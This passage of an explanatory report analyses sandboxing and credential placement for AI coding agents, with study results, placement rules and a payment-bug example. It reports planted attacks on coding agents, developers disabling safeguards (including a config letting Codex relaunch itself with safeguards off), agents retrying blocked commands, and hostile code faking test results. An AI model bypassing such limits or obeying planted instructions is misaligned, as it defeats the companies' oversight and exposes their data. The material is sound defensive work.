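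*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports much smaller slowdowns. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to sequential file reads. Both delays were small next to the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. But those agents did little file work while anyone was waiting. A coding agent installs packages and runs tests, which can open thousands of small files. Wang and Zheng add that gVisor has compatibility problems with some build tools. A company should therefore time its own build under gVisor before choosing it.

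According to Anthropic, a Firecracker microVM adds less than 5 MiB of memory and boots in under 125 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes another agent sandbox built on Firecracker, reports a slightly longer boot time, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either delay hardly matters for a bug fix that takes several minutes. It matters more if a tool starts a new machine for every command, since a short Python command may take only 50 milliseconds. The 5 MiB also doesn't include the memory used by the compiler, tests and services that run inside the machine. Cursor's engineers rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they considered the startup delay and memory use unacceptable.

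Rebuilding the developer's environment is usually a bigger job than starting the machine. Somebody has to install the right compiler, load test data, arrange logins and keep it all up to date. A small company may not be able to afford a pool of prepared machines like Stripe's. Some work cannot move. SideKernel runs Linux, for instance, so a developer can't use it to test a native Mac application.

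### Do agents finish fewer tasks?

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 pairings of a model and an agent program on 89 command-line tasks. They ran each task without limits, then without administrator rights, and then with the added limits of a list of permitted internet addresses and a mostly read-only file system. Under the strictest rules, every pairing's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose, by between 16 and 167 per cent. Seven of the tasks were impossible under those rules. When blocked, the agents seldom gave up early and mostly ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

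For two pairings, Davidovich and colleagues give the success rate at each step:

| | No limits | No administrator rights | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

In both, nearly all of the loss came from removing administrator rights. An agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's ordinary account, so it may never have had those rights. In that case, the added loss from the network and file limits could be much smaller than the headline figures suggest. But each pairing had only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

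In a second study, *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in 23 coding tasks and ran six agents on them with the same model. Network isolation cut the attacks' success rate from 57.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but it lowered task success by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode lowered task success by 34 points, as expected for tasks that require changing code. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced the attacks' effects and slightly improved task success.

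Network isolation is very disruptive because legitimate and hostile code often need the same connection. An allowlist containing only the package registry should be less disruptive than a complete block, because the agent could still download libraries, and it would leave much less room for theft than unrestricted access.

Zhu and colleagues also found that automatically approving every action improved task success but raised attack success from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent. A developer who turns off approvals gets the benefit on every task but notices the danger only if someone attacks her, so she will usually conclude from her own experience that turning them off was a good decision.

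Some tests exaggerate what an agent loses without the internet. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) examined 439 trials in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access, and found that the models looked up the published fix in 312 of them. They passed 96 per cent of the trials in which they retrieved a fix, compared with 71 per cent of those in which they never used the network. Claude models retrieved a fix in only 4 of 445 trials. An agent working on a new bug has no published fix to copy, so the developer loses nothing if the agent can't look for one.

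### What the 84 per cent figure measures

Anthropic reported a benefit to weigh against these costs, an 84 per cent cut in permission prompts from its own use of sandboxing. It did not publish how it calculated this. Part of the drop is by design, since Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. The figure counts only prompts, so it doesn't measure safety or show whether agents finished as many tasks, how much time people saved, whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully, or how many of them kept the sandbox on.

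Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than its other agents. That figure counts stops, while Anthropic counted prompts, so we can't use the two figures to tell which sandbox interrupts people less.

Fewer interruptions are still a good reason to keep a sandbox on, and probably matter more than security to a developer who has never been attacked. But that reason has weakened since Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, because auto mode also removes most prompts and needs no sandbox. Anthropic says that its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, though those customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

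### Defaults and advice

Most of the survey's non-users had never considered a sandbox. Better documentation will not reach people who aren't looking for it, but a sandbox that is on by default will. Many protections currently depend on the developer. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 of the 400 possible agent-mechanism pairs. About half of those were optional features that someone has to turn on.

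Some vendors are moving toward stricter defaults. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned on sandboxing for all users in version 1.14. Its agent's terminal commands need permission to write outside the project or use the network, and they can't write to the `.git` folder even with permission. OpenCode's current defaults are permissive, but Barbaste and colleagues found that it also contains a second version of its permission system, which denies actions unless a rule allows them.

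Developers' permission files show how much it matters which choice is easiest. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5 per cent let the agent run any Python program, 22.2 per cent let it delete files without asking, and only 1.1 per cent contained any rule forbidding an action. Claude Code offers to save a permission when a developer keeps approving similar commands, but developers have to think of prohibitions themselves. The files are not a random sample, because developers normally keep them out of shared repositories, and some developers may keep their prohibitions in another settings file.

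Anthropic's own data also suggests that many developers loosen the limits. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The share of users with some rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Even a developer who wants a sandbox may not get one. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Linux users must first install two packages, and that recent versions of Ubuntu also need a new security profile. A developer who misses a step and overlooks the warning works without a sandbox. A company can prevent this by setting up the sandbox on every laptop and making it compulsory.

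### When people turn the limits off

The main argument against strict defaults is that people remove limits that break ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues reported that frustrated Codex users did this, and found one configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safeguards off. A developer who gives up on an overly strict sandbox may therefore be less protected than she would have been in a looser one.

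Enforced settings stop a developer from reconfiguring the approved agent, but she may install a different one or move the work to a personal computer. The company would then lose both its limits on the agent and its record of the work. This is a reason to enforce a few limits that rarely obstruct honest work, such as a ban on reading `~/.ssh`, and to make exceptions to any others quick to request.

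Explaining the limits to agents more clearly can also reduce the friction. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. Its engineers changed the error messages to name the limit that had blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest requesting permission. The agents then recovered much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell their agents about the limits, so the agents saw only ordinary errors, and some of the lost tasks and extra cost in that test were probably avoidable.

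In the bug-fix example, the company could turn on the sandbox and allow access to its package registry before the developer first uses the agent. It could also let her permit one more address for a single task. The company should track how often developers ask for exceptions or turn the sandbox off. If many of them need the same exception, it should change the default before they find workarounds.

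## Which credentials and data each context may hold

A company that wants strict defaults and few exceptions must first decide what an agent's environment should contain. Government guidance covers part of this, mainly customer data and production systems, and three rules on data, credentials and output can cover most of the rest.

### Three placement rules

Under the **data rule**, a context may hold an asset, such as source code or a customer record, only if everyone who can steer the context is someone the company trusts with that asset, or if every place the context can send data is allowed to receive the asset. People can steer a context if their text or code can influence what runs there, as package authors and strangers who file bug reports can. To steal an asset this way, an outsider must get something in the context to send it, and the asset must reach somewhere he can read it, so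 preventing either one stops the theft.

Code in a context may use a credential only if the company could accept the worst use the credential permits. Some of that code may be hostile, so the company has to judge the credential by what it allows, not by what the agent plans to do with it. The worst use may be a long series of requests, such as a million customer lookups that together copy the database, even if each lookup is harmless on its own.

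Output may run in a more trusted context only after it has been checked outside the context that produced it, because hostile code that controls a sandbox can fake the results of tests run inside it. The check must also cover the exact version that will run, which a Git commit hash can confirm.

In notation, for a context *c* and an asset *a*:

- S(*c*) is the set of parties who can steer *c*.
- D(*c*) is the set of parties who can read what *c* sends out.
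- P(*a*) is the set of parties the company allows to have *a*.

Under the data rule, *a* may sit in *c* only if S(*c*) ⊆ P(*a*) or D(*c*) ⊆ P(*a*), where ⊆ means that everyone in the left set is also in the right set. If both conditions fail, the context has Willison's lethal trifecta for that asset. Public code may sit in any context because its P(*a*) is everyone.

Under the credential rule, a context may hold a credential only if the worst harm that someone in control of the context could do with that credential is no greater than the largest loss the company will accept.

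The output rule lets a source's output run somewhere more trusted only if the output passes a check, and the source can change neither the check nor its verdict.

The sets are often larger than they look. If the agent uses a hosted model, D(*c*) includes the model's provider. S(*c*) includes the model itself, because its mistakes can send data to the wrong place. S(*c*) also grows with time. On a workstation that a developer has kept for three months, it includes the author of every package installed in that period, since any of those packages may have left something running.

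A credential can also enlarge D(*c*). Anthropic warns that an agent with permissive credentials for an allowed domain may send data out through that domain. For example, a token that can post comments on a public repository makes everyone a possible recipient. The company therefore has to apply the data rule again after granting a credential.

### Bell-LaPadula, Denning and Biba

The data and output rules resemble models that researchers developed in the 1970s for military and other shared computers.

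David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrecy. Every program and file has a level, such as secret or unclassified. A program may not read anything above its level or write to anything below it. The ban on writing to lower levels stops a hostile program from copying secrets into a file that anyone can open, even when someone with clearance runs the program. Limiting D(*c*) gives an agent's context the same protection.

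The other way to satisfy the data rule, trusting everyone in S(*c*), fits the Bell-LaPadula model only loosely. Bell and LaPadula exempted some "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down, but these were programs that somebody had reason to believe would not leak information. An agent that reads strangers' text seldom qualifies for that exemption.

Under Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model, when a program combines information from two sources, the result may go only where both sources were allowed to go. If a sandbox holds assets *a* and *b* and relies on limited destinations to protect them, anything it sends might contain both, so every destination in D(*c*) must also be in both P(*a*) and P(*b*). Adding one customer record to a sandbox full of source code therefore further restricts where the sandbox may send anything. Denning's model can track information through the individual steps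 of a program, whereas the data rule treats the whole context as one container. The data rule therefore blocks some harmless output, but nobody has to work out which inputs influenced a model's answer.

Kenneth Biba inverted the secrecy model in 1977 to protect integrity. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself, so code written by an untrusted agent could never reach the product. The output rule also protects integrity, but it lets untrusted work move to a more trusted context after a check. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model for commercial systems is closer to this rule, since it allows certified procedures to turn unverified input into reliable data.

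Biba's policy also restricts reading, while the output rule restricts only running. Unrestricted reading is safe for most programs, but an agent may treat what it reads as instructions. So if a second agent with stronger credentials reads a summary that the sandboxed agent wrote, the company should apply the output rule to the summary too. Another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, lets a program read untrustworthy data and then lowers the program's level to match. The rule that David C passed on is nearly the same, since it lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied its input.

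The credential rule has no counterpart in these three models. It is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, but it caps the possible harm even when a task needs more access.

### What governments advise

Official advice comes in two kinds, some of it about agents in general and some about places where people develop software.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They also recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete. High-impact actions should need a credential issued at that moment, and the system should check permission at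 every request, because an attacker who takes over an agent can otherwise exploit a permission it received at startup.

Read literally, the limit to low-risk tasks could exclude most work on a payment system. A company can lower the risk by removing customer data and production credentials before the agent starts. Reasonable security teams will still disagree about whether changing payment code then counts as low-risk.

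Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed with interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre wants agents always to work in a sandbox, with network access denied by default. The centre counts API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. It recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials and suggests using proxies to add them to requests. The centre is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

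Guidance on development environments is more specific about data. *AI Insights*, the British government's guidance on coding assistants (updated December 2025), says that developers should "never handle sensitive production data or secrets in development environments" and calls direct access to production an unacceptable risk. The technology it describes is mostly code completion and chat, but both points apply more strongly to an agent that can run commands.

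NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework for secure software development, recommends separating the environments for development, building, testing and production. It suggests, as one example, giving each developer a dedicated machine on a non-production network for development and another machine on the production network for everything else. The practices on environments don't mention agents, but they would protect a company from a hijacked agent for the same reason they protect it from a hijacked developer account.

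None of these documents assigns particular keys to laptops, workstations and sandboxes.

### An allocation for ten assets

The table applies the three rules to an agent that reads outside text and installs packages. It assumes that the divided laptop, the cloud workstation and the remote sandbox enforce file limits and an allowlist of destinations, and that the company lets its model provider receive private code. "Test data" means invented records, and "administrator access" means control over the company's shared systems.

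"Held" means that the asset may be in the context, where hostile code could read it. "Proxy" means that code in the context can use the credential through a proxy but cannot read it. "Absent" means that the asset is neither in the context nor reachable through a proxy. A dagger (†) marks answers that published guidance supports for that kind of asset, and the rest are inferences from the rules.

| Asset | Laptop without a sandbox | Divided laptop | Cloud workstation | Remote sandbox |
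|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Private code | Absent | Held | Held | Held |
| Package-read token | Absent | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Repository-write token | Absent | Absent | Proxy | Proxy |
| Model API key | Held, with a spending cap | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Test data | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Customer data | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† |
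| Production access | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† |
| Release-signing key | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Administrator access | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† | Absent† |

The daggers for customer data and production access are based on *AI Insights*, and NIST's guidance on separate machines also supports withholding production access. The daggers for administrator access are based on the six agencies' ban on broad access. The National Cyber Security Centre supports proxies in general, but which keys to put behind one is an inference.

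The table describes only the agent's zone of the divided laptop. The developer can keep other credentials elsewhere on the machine if the boundary prevents the agent from accessing them.

### The disputed cells

**Private code on a laptop without a sandbox.** The ban on this is the strictest answer in the table, and most developers would ignore it. The data rule does allow private code there if the company trusts everyone in S(*c*), which might be true when the agent reads only colleagues' text and uses only packages the company has vetted. But one unvetted package breaks that condition, and nothing on the laptop would reveal the change. An agent without a sandbox is better suited to public code on a spare machine, which is in effect what the first column allows.

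An agent without a sandbox needs the **model API key**, or a login in its place, to work. Holding the key is tolerable if a thief could only use it to spend a small, capped amount, but not if it also gives access to stored files or other agents' memory, as the standard key did in Darktrace's test. The three other contexts can enforce a boundary between the agent and a proxy, so they don't need to hold the key.

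Some teams put a read-only package token in the sandbox, which is harmless if the registry contains only public packages. If the registry also contains the company's own packages, anyone who steals the token could use it to read private code from anywhere until it expires.

An agent on a divided laptop doesn't need a **repository-write token**, because it can leave its commits in the project folder for the developer to push. A remote context needs some way to return its work. If it pushes through a proxy that accepts pushes to only one branch, the worst it can do with that access is put bad code on that branch, provided that the push doesn't start a build with valuable secrets.

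Only a release server that works on reviewed code should be able to request signatures made with the release-signing key. Many companies already keep this key in a separate service that signs files on request, but letting the agent reach that service through a proxy would still break the credential rule. Even if the agent never read the key, hostile code could have the service sign a malicious program, which customers' computers would then accept as genuine.

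**Administrator access.** The six agencies allow for some agents taking privileged actions, with a fresh credential and human approval each time, but fixing code rarely requires such actions. Full control of a disposable virtual machine is safer, because the worst an agent could do with it is destroy a machine the company was going to delete anyway. Davidovich and colleagues' results suggest that losing administrator rights can prevent an agent from completing many tasks, but an agent can have those rights inside a disposable machine without being given anything in the bottom row of the table.

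**Read-only production access.** Making an agent's access to production logs read-only protects the service from damage, but it doesn't satisfy the data rule. Logs often contain customer data, and the agent that reads them may also be running an untrusted package.

The last three columns are almost identical because the table assumes that each boundary works. If one fails, hostile code on a divided laptop reaches the developer's own keys, while on a remote machine it reaches whatever the host holds. The cloud workstation's particular weakness is age, since one that nobody has rebuilt for months may well hold credentials or data that the table lists as absent. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary of NVIDIA's advice, recommends rebuilding long-running sandboxes on a schedule if the company can't destroy them after each task.

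### A bug in a payment service

Suppose the company's payment service refunds some Japanese customers a hundredth of what it owes them. Somewhere the code divides yen amounts by 100, although the yen has no smaller unit in everyday use. To find and fix the bug, the developer needs the service's private code, a new package that handles currencies, a test database and production logs that show which refunds were too small.

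If a developer runs an agent on her laptop without a sandbox, all of these credentials and data end up in one place, along with her other keys. The split setup divides them among four contexts.

**The logs stay on a production machine.** She opens them on a separate computer that runs no agent, as NIST's example suggests. A fixed script copies out the currency, amount, error code and software version of each failed refund, and leaves out names, account numbers and free text. Leaving out the free text protects customers' privacy and keeps the agent from reading any instructions a customer may have typed into a refund note. She reads the extract before it leaves. Releasing the extract is a write down in Bell and LaPadula's terms, so it needs somebody with the authority to approve it.

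**The package goes to an internal registry.** *AI Insights* warns that models sometimes invent package version numbers, and that attackers can publish malicious code under those numbers, so the developer checks the version against a trusted source. NIST's draft *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) recommends identifying packages by cryptographic hash and storing them internally, so that nobody can swap the contents later. The internal registry should not forward the sandbox's requests to the public one, because hostile code could hide stolen data in the name of a package it requests.

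**The agent works in a remote sandbox.** The sandbox holds the private code, the package, the log extract and a test database with invented customers. It can contact only the model's provider, the internal registry and the company's code repository, and proxies supply the keys.

The data rule gives these sets:

- S(*c*) = {staff, the model, package authors}
- D(*c*) = {staff, the model provider}
- P(private code) = {staff, the model provider}

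Package authors can steer the sandbox but aren't allowed to have the code, so the first condition fails. Everyone in D(*c*) is allowed to have the code, so the second condition holds and the code can stay in the sandbox. For the raw logs, P contains only the staff on call for the payment service, so neither condition holds, which is why she made an extract.

**The fix moves through a build server.** The agent pushes the fix to one branch. A build server with no valuable secrets then reruns the tests, because the sandbox's results don't count as an outside check. The branch can't change the instructions the server uses. Britain's environment department, Defra, tells its developers to scan AI output for hardcoded keys before they commit it, and the same scan should run at this stage. The code's owner then reviews the change, as NIST's framework suggests. Under the Home Office's *SEGAS-00020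 Use AI*, a British standard for government engineers, the developer would also mark the commit as AI-assisted so that investigators can find it later.

A separate release server holds the signing key. *DevSecOps Practices* describes a control gate between each stage and the next, and NIST adds that automated controls should support manual authorisation of a release, not replace it. A person therefore has to approve the release even if every test passes.

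### Counting credential-hours

One way to compare the two arrangements is to count credential-hours, the number of credentials that code in the agent's context can read or use multiplied by the number of hours it can do so. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the task takes four hours and the laptop holds ten credentials: an SSH key, a repository token, cloud credentials, Kubernetes credentials, a package-publishing token, a package-read token, a model API key, a test-database password, a login for the production logs and a browser session with administrator access. Without a sandbox, all ten are exposed for the full four hours, a total of 40 credential-hours.

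In the split version, the remote sandbox exposes four:

- The model API key is usable through a proxy for four hours, which counts as 4.
- The package-read token is usable through a proxy for 15 minutes during setup, which counts as 0.25.
- The repository-write token is usable through a proxy for 15 minutes at the end, which counts as 0.25.
- The password for the test database is readable for four hours, which counts as 4.

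The total falls by nearly 80 per cent, to 8.5. The only credential hostile code could copy is a throwaway password to a database of fictional people, which disappears with the sandbox.

The count is useful for spotting keys that an agent has for no reason, but it can easily mislead because an hour with the administrator session counts the same as an hour with the test password. Suppose the company leaves the agent on the laptop and removes every credential except the administrator session. The count falls to 4, less than half the figure for the split version, yet an attacker could still take over the company's systems.

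Weighting each hour by the possible loss would help a little, but the loss figures would be guesses, and a program can do its worst damage in the first minute. It makes more sense to apply the credential rule first, as a pass-or-fail test, and use the hour count only to compare arrangements that pass.

The credential-hour count stops when the task ends, but a stolen key may keep working. If a hostile package reads a token with 30 days left, the thief has up to 720 hours to use it, even if the package ran for only a minute. If the package stays on the laptop for a full day, the original 40 credential-hours become 240. Credentials that expire with the job, as ASD's ACSC recommends, limit how long a thief can use them, and destroying the sandbox removes any package left in it.

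The total does not count data exposure, so copying the payment service's entire source code adds nothing to it. It also excludes the risk of a flaw in the credential proxy, like the one in Docker's.

### When the agent has to read customer data

Suppose the extract doesn't explain every failure. Some refunds also fail in other currencies, and the developer suspects the cause is in the customers' records, perhaps an unusual character in a name or an old address format. Her script removed those details.

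She should first look at a few of the records herself, on the production machine. If she finds the cause, she can invent a record with the same feature and give that to the agent. This follows all the published advice, and for a handful of failures is probably quicker than the alternatives.

If there are thousands of failures and no visible pattern, she may want the agent's help. One option is a query service. The agent writes a question, such as how many failed refunds involve names longer than 40 characters, and the service runs it on the production side and returns only a count, so the agent never receives a record. But a long series of narrow questions can reveal facts about one person, so the service has to refuse to return counts below some minimum and limit the number of questions. The credential rule covers this case because the worst use the service permits is the whole series of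 questions.

If counts aren't enough, the company can create a second sandbox just for diagnosis and put only the affected records in it. The data rule is harder to satisfy here than for source code. Customers wrote some of the text in those records and can use it to steer the agent, so the company can't meet the first condition by trusting everyone in S(*c*). It has to limit D(*c*) to people who may see the records, so the sandbox gets no access to a registry, a repository or the internet. The company has to install the sandbox's packages before adding the records.

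The model's provider is still in D(*c*) unless the company runs the model itself. Sending the provider customer records may require a new contract and a data protection impact assessment, which *AI Insights* tells teams to arrange with their commercial colleagues. A locally hosted model avoids the problem. Turner describes the strictest of the National Cyber Security Centre's four levels of network restriction as a local model with no external network access.

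By Denning's reasoning, anything the agent writes after reading the records might contain part of them, including a one-line diagnosis or a suggested patch. Somebody who may see the records therefore has to read the diagnosis, write an invented record that triggers the same failure, and carry only that record to the first sandbox. The agent there fixes the bug without receiving any real customer's details. The company destroys the diagnosis sandbox and the copied records together.

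Official advice differs on whether to allow personal data in the diagnosis sandbox. The Home Office permits personal data in AI tools with explicit approval. *AI Insights* would keep it out of any development environment, so the company would have to treat the sandbox as part of production, with the same access controls and records. The six agencies advise limiting use to non-sensitive tasks, which would rule it out. A company that goes ahead accepts a risk that the agencies advise against, and a named person should make that decision.

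Some of the National Cyber Security Centre's other suggestions apply here. The company can run the diagnosis during office hours, when staff can watch it, and keep the logs somewhere the agent can't change them. Staff also need a way to cut the sandbox's connections to the network and the model immediately, because stopping the agent's own process may not stop everything it started.
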